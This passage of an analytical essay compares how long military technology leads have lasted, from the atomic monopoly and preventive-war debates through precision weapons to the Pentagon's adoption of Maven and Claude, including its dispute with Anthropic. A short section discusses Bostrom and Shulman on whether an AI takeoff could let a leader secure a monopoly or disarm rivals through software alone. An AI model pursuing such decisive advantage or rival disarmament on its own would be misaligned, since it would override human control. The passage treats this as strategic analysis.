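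The Berlin crisis shows how little practical use the monopoly was. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to the Western-held part of the city. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, and newspapers took them for atomic bombers, but none could carry an atomic bomb. He also refused to give the military custody of the bombs, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The West broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. In 1950 China entered the Korean War against the United States, even though the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five.

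### Getting the Soviet date wrong

American leaders would probably have hurried more if they had known how little time they had. Scientists close to the project, including Vannevar Bush and James Conant, guessed in 1944 and 1945 that another country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need up to twenty. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. It repeated both dates in a memorandum on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, although the air force had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion. A long-range war plan of March 1948 had assumed that the Soviet Union would still have no bomb in 1952.

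Groves had counted on a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviet Union. Ord reports that Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. But low-grade ore is common, and Moscow could get round the shortage by spending enough. The Soviet Union had also seized German uranium stocks, which brought forward its first reactor by about a year. Groves's mistake was the opposite of the one the British made in 1909, when they overlooked a real bottleneck in German armour plate.

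Spies also saved the Soviet programme time, with estimates ranging from one or two years to five. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb could be built at all, which the United States revealed by bombing Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had run a small programme since 1943, starting with about 20 scientists, and expanded it enormously in August 1945. It then took four years to build a bomb, about a year longer than the United States had needed from September 1942, even though the country had just lost more than 20 million people in the war.

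### The case for preventive war

Some Americans and a few Europeans wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to, before the American monopoly ended. They argued that the Soviet Union was bound to get the bomb, that war with it was likely, and that the war would be far worse once both sides had atomic weapons. Groves wrote soon after the war that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances possess the bomb, and would destroy any attempt to make one. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the implosion bomb, reportedly asked why the United States shouldn't bomb the Russians today if the plan was to bomb them tomorrow.

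In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control uranium and atomic technology, and America would eventually give up its bombs. Under the plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted and rejected the plan. For a few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have wanted the West to make it accept by threatening war.

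Some people in the armed forces openly supported preventive war as late as 1950. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Days later the head of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and he rejected it again in later writing.

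NSC 68, a secret strategy review from April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union for both moral and practical reasons. It judged that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, that the bombs would not force Moscow to give in, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Nobody had decided what a war would be for, either. In 1947 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the air force complained that planners did not know whether to aim at Soviet industry, the army, the Communist Party or the population.

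The United States still ruled out preventive war in 1954, even with stronger forces and more than ten times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. That year, a study group working for the military chiefs suggested bringing on a war before the Soviet Union became too dangerous. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected the idea and asked what anyone would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. His government then made this rejection official policy.

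### Could the lead have been decisive?

The small stockpile of 1947 was partly a choice, and a more determined government could have built a much larger one. On 30 July 1945 Groves told the army's chief of staff to expect three or four bombs in September, about as many in October, at least five in November and seven in December. If the plants had met that forecast and then continued at seven a month, the United States would have had about 19 bombs at the end of 1945 and about 100 a year later. It would have reached the 133 bombs in the later war plan in May 1947, more than two years before the Soviet test.

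The United States had enough money to build a large atomic force sooner than it did. Ord calculates that the bomb programme up to August 1945 cost as much as nine days of American war spending. Modifying a B-29 to carry atomic bombs cost $32,500, and the country had built nearly 4,000 B-29s. If the government had kept its wartime staff and trained assembly teams, it could probably have been ready to launch a large atomic attack by 1948. Soviet defences would also have been weaker then, because the best Soviet jet fighter, the MiG-15, did not reach units until 1949.

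The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during its monopoly, or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatened to destroy any country's nuclear industry, carrying out the threat if necessary.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post for an online group reading the book, Joshua Fox suggested that America could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, replaced them quickly and dominated the world. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would only have given it a reason to take the rest of Europe.

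The reply is convincing for 1945 and 1946, when America had a handful of bombs, but less so for the 200 or more that the faster schedule would have produced by early 1948. That many bombs might well have stopped the Soviet atomic programme, at least for some years. But Harmon's committee found that even 133 would not stop the Soviet army, and American intelligence did not know where all the atomic sites were. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to accept millions of deaths and the probable loss of Western Europe for a time, and then inspect or occupy the largest country in the world. Four years may have been long enough to win such a war, but a government that had just sent its soldiers home seems unlikely to have chosen to fight it.

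### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test prompted Truman to speed up American production by approving new reactors and uranium plants, and the Korean War brought more money. The workforce in the American weapons complex rose from about 55,000 in 1947 to more than 142,000 in 1952. In January 1950 Truman also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei and can be hundreds of times as powerful.

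The United States tested a fusion device on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, but the device was the size of a small building and no aircraft could carry it. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that an aircraft could carry, though most of its energy came from fission. The Americans tested a more practical design in March 1954 and put a few hydrogen bombs into service that year. On 22 November 1955 a Soviet bomber dropped a true hydrogen bomb, six months before an American bomber did.

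The length of the American lead therefore depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The lead was nine months if measured to the first Soviet bomb that used any fusion, and almost 37 months if measured to the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union was first to drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft.

### Bostrom's comparison of technology races

Bostrom compared the two superpowers in six technologies that both thought strategically important:

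| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
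| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that the leader in such a race is typically a few months to a few years ahead. He compared this lead with the length of an AI "takeoff", the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible. Bostrom added that even a six-month lead might be decisive in a takeoff lasting a year, if most of the progress comes in the last few months.

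This is a fairly accurate summary of how soon a second country gets its first example of a technology. But six races between the same two rivals are a small sample, and Bostrom notes that the gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

The time between two countries' first tests is a poor guide to military advantage. The 49 months between the first American and Soviet fission bomb tests cover the years when the United States had few bombs to use and leave out those when it had hundreds more than its rival. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile four months before the United States did, but the Americans then built them faster. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had more than 150 ready and the Soviet Union had about 40.

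Bostrom could reply that AI is different because a program's owner can run a second copy without first building a plant like Oak Ridge. He thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. The British didn't need factories to exploit their lead either, but they made little use of it.

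Shulman and Armstrong, in an outline of a paper on AI arms races, agree with the dominance doctrine that AI could make a short lead matter more than it did in 1945, because a rival only months behind could be many generations of technology behind. The leader could then secure a monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than it would have taken the United States in the 1940s. Because the early atomic bombs were weak, their argument depends on the leader having far better weapons. Somebody would still have to build those weapons in useful numbers before the rival caught up, unless the AI could disarm the rival through software alone.

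## Precision weapons and stealth, 1972–2003

A guided weapon corrects its course after it is fired or dropped. American aircraft first used laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, and more than half of the bombs hit their targets directly. Yet the US Air Force did not build its bombing plans around guided weapons until after the Gulf War of 1991. This delay is the best evidence for the view that AI will take decades to change armed forces.

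This case is also the closest earlier example of computing changing war, because guided weapons needed small, reliable electronics. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) gives the example of the Sparrow air-to-air missile. American crews fired more than 600 in Vietnam, and fewer than one in ten destroyed its target, partly because the missile's hand-soldered vacuum tubes were hard to maintain. A version with solid-state electronics went into production in 1976 and worked much better.

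### Laser-guided bombs in Vietnam

A laser-guided bomb has a sensor in its nose that detects laser light reflected off the target, and it steers towards that light while someone keeps a laser pointed at the target. The first laser was built in 1960. US Army engineers developed the guidance method between 1962 and 1965, and in May 1967 Texas Instruments won a $1.35 million contract to make 50 guidance kits, which fitted onto ordinary bombs. Crews were dropping the new bombs on North Vietnam a year later.

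Air forces measure bombing accuracy by the radius of the circle, centered on the aiming point, within which half the bombs should land. Watts gives a radius of 500 feet for pilots dive-bombing heavily defended targets with unguided bombs, and 10 to 15 feet for laser-guided ones.

The Thanh Hoa bridge, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, carried most of the supplies going south from the capital. Between 1965 and 1968 American forces flew about 870 sorties against it and lost eleven aircraft without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972 fourteen aircraft attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones, and knocked one span off its support. From February 1972 to February 1973 American forces dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, and nearly half were direct hits.

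Even so, these bombs were probably at most a third of one per cent of the tonnage that American aircraft dropped in the region between 1962 and 1973. Over the most heavily defended areas, the air force depended on six laser pods, which each hung under an aircraft and kept the beam on the target while the pilot manoeuvred. It lost two of them in July 1972 and was unlikely to get more that summer.

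### Why the air force waited

General John Vogt, who had commanded much of the 1972 bombing, was in charge of American air forces in Europe in 1975. He said that lasers "simply aren't the answer" there, because Europe had darkness or very bad weather for nine months of the year. He was right about the clouds, but the air force did little to get around the problem, and it did not recognise how badly European humidity weakened a laser beam until the late 1980s.

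Many officers also thought that a new fighter, the F-16, had made guided bombs unnecessary. Its computer showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land, and pilots got excellent results on practice ranges. But an aiming error of 5 milliradians adds 5 feet to the miss for every 1,000 feet from the target. A pilot in a 45-degree dive who releases a bomb 3,500 feet above the ground is about 5,000 feet from the target, so the bomb misses by about 25 feet. Over Iraq in 1991, pilots often released at 18,000 feet to stay out of reach of guns and small missiles. From that height, the same error produced a miss of 127 feet, which would leave many targets standing.

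Watts puts most of the blame on the beliefs of fighter pilots. They had earned their standing in a squadron by skill at dive-bombing, which laser-guided bombs made less important, and their commanders preferred to spend money on aircraft. Some of the evidence supports this. In the late 1980s the air force and navy successfully tested cheap kits that would guide a bomb through cloud, then ignored them until after the Gulf War. But better equipment also made a large difference. Pods for finding targets at night reached some units only in the early 1980s, and without them even a willing squadron could have used laser-guided bombs only in clear daylight.

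### Assault Breaker and the F-117

In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO, which planned to stop them with nuclear weapons if necessary. American planners wanted an alternative. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began a programme called Assault Breaker. An aircraft's radar would find tanks far behind the front and guide a missile towards them. The missile would then release small bombs that each homed in on a tank. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003) describes a test in New Mexico in December 1982 in which five of the bombs hit five tanks.

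The army and air force then pursued different parts of the idea. The air force wanted weapons for piloted aircraft, and the army wanted ground launchers and helicopters. Congress pushed them into joint programmes in 1983, which produced a radar aircraft, JSTARS, and an army missile, ATACMS. Both were used in combat in 1991, although JSTARS was still a test aircraft. DARPA's own short history, *Assault Breaker*, fairly credits the programme with laying the foundation for several successful weapons, but Van Atta and colleagues found that the armed forces had still not fielded the whole system two decades after the test.

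Stealth aircraft were developed faster. Their shape and materials send very little radar energy back to the enemy's receiver. The air force saw little use for a slow aircraft that would fly only at night, and agreed to share the cost of a demonstrator only if buying stealth aircraft later did not take money from programmes it valued more. According to Ponder's *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*, the demonstrator, Have Blue, first flew on 1 December 1977. Airman Magazine's *Airframe* dates the start of production of the F-117, the combat version, to November 1978. The first F-117 was ready 31 months later, and the F-117 force became operational in 1983.

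The F-117 took less than six years from demonstration to working unit, largely because William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, wanted it. He supervised the programme through a panel he chaired, and the programme skipped the usual development and prototype stages. But Lockheed built fewer than 70 of the aircraft, and the air force did not use them on a large scale until 1991.

### Bombs guided by satellite

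The Global Positioning System (GPS) lets a receiver work out its position from the timing of satellite signals. The Pentagon put the air force in charge of developing it in 1973, and the first satellite of the regular series went into orbit in 1978. A bomb with a GPS receiver can fly to a set of coordinates through cloud, smoke or darkness.

In the Gulf War, both services again had trouble using laser-guided bombs through cloud, and in 1991 they merged their separate projects. The merged project produced the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), another guidance kit for ordinary bombs. In October 1996, three B-2 bombers dropped 16 bombs with an early version of this guidance on 16 targets, destroying 13 and damaging the other three.

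JDAM entered service in December 1998, and B-2s dropped 652 over Serbia the following year. By October 2001, when the war in Afghanistan began, several other types of aircraft could carry it. JDAMs made up 57% of the 12,001 guided weapons that American forces used in the first 176 days. The Pentagon had about 11,500 kits when the war began, feared that it would run out of them by spring, and paid for a second production line. It could afford so many because a kit cost about $21,000, compared with nearly $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

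| | Demonstration | Funding | First units | First use in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | 1966–67 | 1965 for prototypes, 1967 for kits | 1968 | 1972 |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | 1977 | 1978 | 1983 | 1991 |
| Assault Breaker's radar aircraft and missile | 1982 | 1978 for tests, 1983 for joint programmes | 1991, partly with test aircraft | 2003, for the radar aircraft |
| JDAM | Late 1980s without GPS, 1996 with it | 1991 for the joint programme | 1998 | 2001 |

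### The wars of 1991 and 2003

Most of the bombs dropped in the Gulf War were unguided, although television coverage made guided bombs famous. Air Power Australia's *Desert Storm An Analytical Perspective* puts guided weapons at 7,400 of the 88,500 tons dropped, or 8.4%. Their share by number was also below 10%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Shock air forces hit Iraq*. In the Iraq war of 2003, guided weapons made up 68% of the 29,199 munitions used, according to Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003).

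The shortage in 1991 was mainly of sensors. More than a hundred American aircraft could find a target and guide a bomb to it with a laser, far more than in 1972, but most of the others could not. Aircraft carriers also had little room to store bombs. The navy saved many of its guidance kits for the ground offensive, which lasted only 100 hours. It dropped only 632 laser-guided bombs, while the air force dropped 8,345.

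Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War as an example of how decisive a technological lead can be, but people still dispute how well the new weapons worked. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, a review by the auditors of the US Congress, accused the Pentagon and its contractors of overstating the performance of the F-117 and laser-guided bombs. The air force's survey of the war reported that F-117 pilots hit their targets with nearly 80% of the 2,065 bombs they dropped, but the auditors thought the rate might have been as low as 55%. Watts, who worked on the survey, replies that even 55% would be enough to transform air warfare, and he is probably right, given how rarely ordinary bombs hit anything small.

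After the war, the air force began equipping nearly all its fighters to use laser-guided bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that bad weather still stopped attacks on Serbia for days at a time in 1999. Training also lagged. When navy pilots attacked air defences in Afghanistan in 2001, about half their laser-guided bombs missed. The pilots had practised little with the bombs, and their laser pod was unreliable.

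In March 2003, a three-day sandstorm hit Iraq, and many Iraqi commanders apparently assumed it would hide their movements. JSTARS aircraft tracked their vehicles by radar through the storm, and bombers dropped JDAMs on the coordinates. Al-Nida, one of Iraq's best divisions, shrank from 13,000 soldiers to about 1,000 without fighting American ground troops, as frightened men deserted. This combination of radar tracking and precision bombing was close to what Assault Breaker's designers had imagined 25 years earlier. It required radar aircraft, a full set of satellites, thousands of cheap bombs, data links and trained crews, all at the same time.

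### What Soviet officers saw

Soviet officers predicted much of this before most Americans did. Adamski's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* describes how they argued from the mid-1970s that new sensors, computers and accurate weapons would change war as much as tanks or nuclear weapons had. They imagined a "reconnaissance-strike complex" that would find a target, pass its position to a weapon and destroy the target before it could move. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who led the General Staff from 1977, said in 1984 that such systems could have effects close to those of nuclear weapons. American officers mostly saw the same technology as a better way to hit the second wave of a Soviet attack.

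Soviet planners had also worked out a partial answer to NATO's planned strikes on the forces waiting behind the front. Some armoured groups could break into NATO territory early and disrupt its headquarters and weapons. The Soviet army practised this in 1981, before Assault Breaker had passed its final test.

But the Soviet Union could not field the complex. Leese (2023) recounts that Ogarkov told the American journalist Leslie Gelb off the record in 1983 that his country could not match American weapons for a generation or two. Modern military power depended on computers, Ogarkov said, and in America even small children played with them. He wanted more money for new technology, but he had fallen out with the defence minister over spending and the invasion of Afghanistan, and he lost his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power the next year, wanted to restrain military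 spending, and the economy was soon in serious trouble.

No other country caught up quickly either. *Precision Strike*, from CSBA, the think tank that published Watts's history, says many observers in the early 1990s expected these weapons to spread fast. In CSBA's *The Globalization of Precision Strike*, Watts found that for two decades only the United States had been able to use the full combination far from home. Satellites and surveillance aircraft were very expensive, and few governments needed to bomb targets on the other side of the world.

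In the window formula, the American conversion lag (C1) was long, but the rivals' lag (C2) was longer. By the 1990s other countries could buy good computers, so a lead in basic technology, the equivalent of an AI lead, explains less of the gap. A country that converts slowly can therefore still have a very long advantage window if everyone else is slower. The response lag (R) was sometimes much shorter. Within months of the fall of Baghdad in 2003, Iraqi insurgents were drawing American troops into street fighting, where accurate bombs were much less useful.

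### Horowitz on cost and reorganisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Rich states quickly copy something that is expensive but familiar, as Germany copied the dreadnought. If an innovation is cheap but requires a different kind of organisation, newer groups may adopt it before established ones. If it is expensive and also requires major organisational change, like the aircraft carrier, few states manage to adopt it and the leader stays ahead for a long time.

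Long-range precision strike fits the last description, even though the bombs were cheap, but AI may not. In a later essay on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compares the technology to electricity or the combustion engine, and expects it to spread quickly if civilian companies develop most of it. The cost to each army would then be fairly low, and reorganisation would be the main obstacle.

One reply is that AI could do much of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects a radar aircraft to a missile. That would have helped Assault Breaker, but the army and air force would still have disagreed about who should own the weapons.

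AI that helps officers do their existing jobs may meet little resistance. Pilots liked the F-16's bombing computer, which made them better at a skill they already valued, but were much less enthusiastic about bombs that made that skill less important. An AI system that threatens a whole career path could take a long time to get approved, however well it works.

### Ding on general-purpose technologies

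In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading a technology through their whole economies, and that dominating one new industry matters less. His argument applies to technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computing, which take several decades to spread. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through many industries and pulled ahead. In the 1980s, Japan led in several branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers came into wider use. Ding thinks that spreading a technology mainly requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each workplace.

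Ogarkov made much the same point in his remark about children and computers. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists and a far-sighted General Staff, but too few people and factories that used computers every day.

AI could weaken this argument by doing the work of ordinary engineers. A country with enough computing power would then need fewer trained people, and the technology might spread through its economy in years. This would not necessarily help the leader, because a rival short of engineers would have the most to gain, so C2 might fall by more than C1.

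### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies similar reasoning to AI. It separates the invention of new methods, the development of products, and their adoption and wide diffusion. Invention can be very fast, but diffusion takes decades because people, organisations and laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, which would include most weapons. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) takes a similar view of the contest between the United States and China, calling it a "diffusion marathon".

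Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. The two discuss an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, within two years of the first popular product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. They answer that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, which weakens the point about working hours. But a chatbot needs only a browser, whereas an air force that wants to use AI in combat may have to replace radios, sensors and aircraft.

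Sarma and colleagues raised the possibility that AI will speed up its own adoption, which is a harder objection for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Electric motors and laser-guided bombs could not speed up their own adoption, so the time they took to spread may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will.

How much time AI would save depends on what caused the delay. Texas Instruments took only about a year to get from its first production contract to bombs in combat, so faster engineering could have saved at most that year. Most of the next 23 years went to sensors, aircraft, training and persuading pilots. AI might have shortened some of that work, particularly on sensors and training. But the F-117 reached its first unit in six years without AI, because a senior official protected its budget and excused it from the usual procedures.

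## AI software in the American armed forces

Software needs no new shipyard, uranium plant or airframe, so it ought to be the quickest way to turn an AI model into a military advantage. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, is a good test of this. In 2026 its successor, the Maven Smart System, helped American forces choose thousands of targets in a war with Iran. By then the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

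### From drone video to target lists

In 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. That April Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a small team under an air force general, Jack Shanahan, to have AI review some of the video. People labelled the vehicles and buildings in many thousands of images, and contractors trained image-recognition models on the labelled images. By December, analysts in the campaign against Islamic State were using the first models.

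Getting such models to work reliably took much longer. Shanahan and Philip Reiner, in their foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), write that the Pentagon's early algorithms failed "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing fell short and when the stakes were highest. In 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the army's XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow.

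The project also lost a major contractor in 2019, when Google let its contract lapse after thousands of employees had protested in 2018 against the company's part in it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map. Image models mark possible targets, and an officer can check one, match it to an aircraft or missile and pass the task to a unit without switching programs. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using the system, could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

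In February 2024 American forces used Maven to help find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) that the Pentagon signed a five-year contract that May to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. In November Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. A language model can summarise reports, answer questions about them and help rank a list of targets, which the older image models could not do.

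### Maven in the war with Iran

In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the Pentagon's 2026 campaign against Iran, the command responsible for the Middle East used Claude within Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry (*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). They put the tempo at more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

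These figures measure activity, not how many targets Maven found that people would have missed, how many it identified correctly, or what the strikes achieved. The comparison with 2003 is also a poor test of the software, because American sensors and weapons improved over the 23 years in between. And because air forces list fixed targets long before a war, some of the first thousand may only have needed ranking.

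Kane and Chaudhry worry most about errors that people fail to notice. They cite a 2025 test in which leading language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The test measures what a model can recall unaided, so it probably overstates the error rate of a newer model working from intelligence reports. Their point about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is stronger, because a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates looks reliable even when it is wrong.

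Speed makes this worse by leaving less time to check each target. If twenty officers are on duty at all times and must check 1,000 targets a day, an officer can spend about 29 minutes on each. Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, gives a later figure of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave less than six minutes for each.

### Years for the platform, days for a new model

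James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the same conference as Stanley that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Claude played a part in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. In August a Pentagon official said that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release, as reported in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

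| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Start of Project Maven to the first models in use | 8 months |
| Start of Project Maven to about 50,000 users of the Maven Smart System | 8 years 9 months |
| Announcement of Claude for defence agencies to its reported use in Venezuela | 14 months |
| Growth from 50,000 users to more than 100,000 | About 8 months |
| Release of a Gemini model to its integration by the Pentagon | 4 days |

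The conversion lag for AI software can therefore be almost nine years or four days, depending on the starting point. The longer figure includes the time spent labelling data, connecting sensors and databases, getting permission to run on secret networks, and giving people accounts and training. Adding a new model to a system that already has all this avoids most of that work.

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) argues that a military AI system must succeed first as a software project, then as a data-management project, and only then as a machine-learning project. Failure at any stage can stop the whole effort. Armed forces find this especially hard because one unit usually runs the computers, another builds the models and a third uses them. Maven has at least reduced the number of separate systems, replacing "six, eight, ten" earlier ones according to *Maven is becoming the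 Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

Some of the nine years were spent waiting for better AI. Language models in 2017 could not have ranked a list of targets, and commanders had little reason to reorganise their headquarters around a program that mistook trucks for tanks. The war then gave them a strong reason, and the number of users doubled within months. A country starting today could probably build a similar system in much less than nine years, because good models are already available.

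A country could also buy a military AI system. In November 2026 Poland signed a contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Polish forces will still have to connect their own sensors and databases and train their staff, but Palantir has already done much of the engineering.

Computing power is a further limit. Mazol said the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It has asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, under which contractors would run government-owned data centres, and also wants computers in shipping containers near the front. These projects need buildings, chips and electricity, so even gaining a military advantage through software depends partly on construction.

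### The strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set the 30-day deadline for integrating new commercial models. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any rule on testing, contracts or hiring that is not set by law.

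The Gemini model shows that the 30-day target is achievable. On 1 May, the department also raised the number of companies whose models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Other parts of the strategy have gone less well. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects, which were supposed to show small teams improving their systems quickly in near-operational conditions. By mid-August it had said nothing about where the projects stood.

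In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the Maven system a funded programme, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of the financial year in September. The order came almost nine years after Project Maven began, and after the department had raised the ceiling on the system's contract to more than $1 billion. For most of its life Maven had spread to many users without the usual budget status, which suggests that the formal steps matter less for software than for a warship.

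Kane and Chaudhry support the removal of old barriers but think the department has neglected testing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but did not name an office to ensure this or provide money for the work. Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste could slow adoption in the end, because soldiers who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

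The opposite danger is that a model becomes outdated while officials are testing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release new versions several times a year, so a twelve-month approval process would give soldiers a model that newer versions had already replaced. The best solution is probably to prepare tests before a model arrives, so that staff can run them within days. That requires testers, secure computers and realistic military data, which all take longer than 30 days to assemble.

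### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose Anthropic had barred. But it would not accept the restriction, and on 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to his terms. Anthropic refused, putting at risk a contract worth up to $200 million.

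Hegseth then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The armed forces were already using Claude in the Iran war, as Ticong noted in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026). On 17 March Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

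Connecting a new model may take days, but people also have to change how they work. According to Scientific American, operators spend months learning which prompts work badly with a model and which answers need a second look. Those with the most elaborate routines around Claude have the most to relearn. Lauren Kahn, who researches automation bias, worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

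The ban also affected weapons makers. In mid-July the air force told many of its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, meanwhile kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which its officials considered too useful to give up.

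The courts added to the uncertainty. Hegseth had issued designations against Anthropic under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of them was unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked his order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still thought a rehearing was likely.

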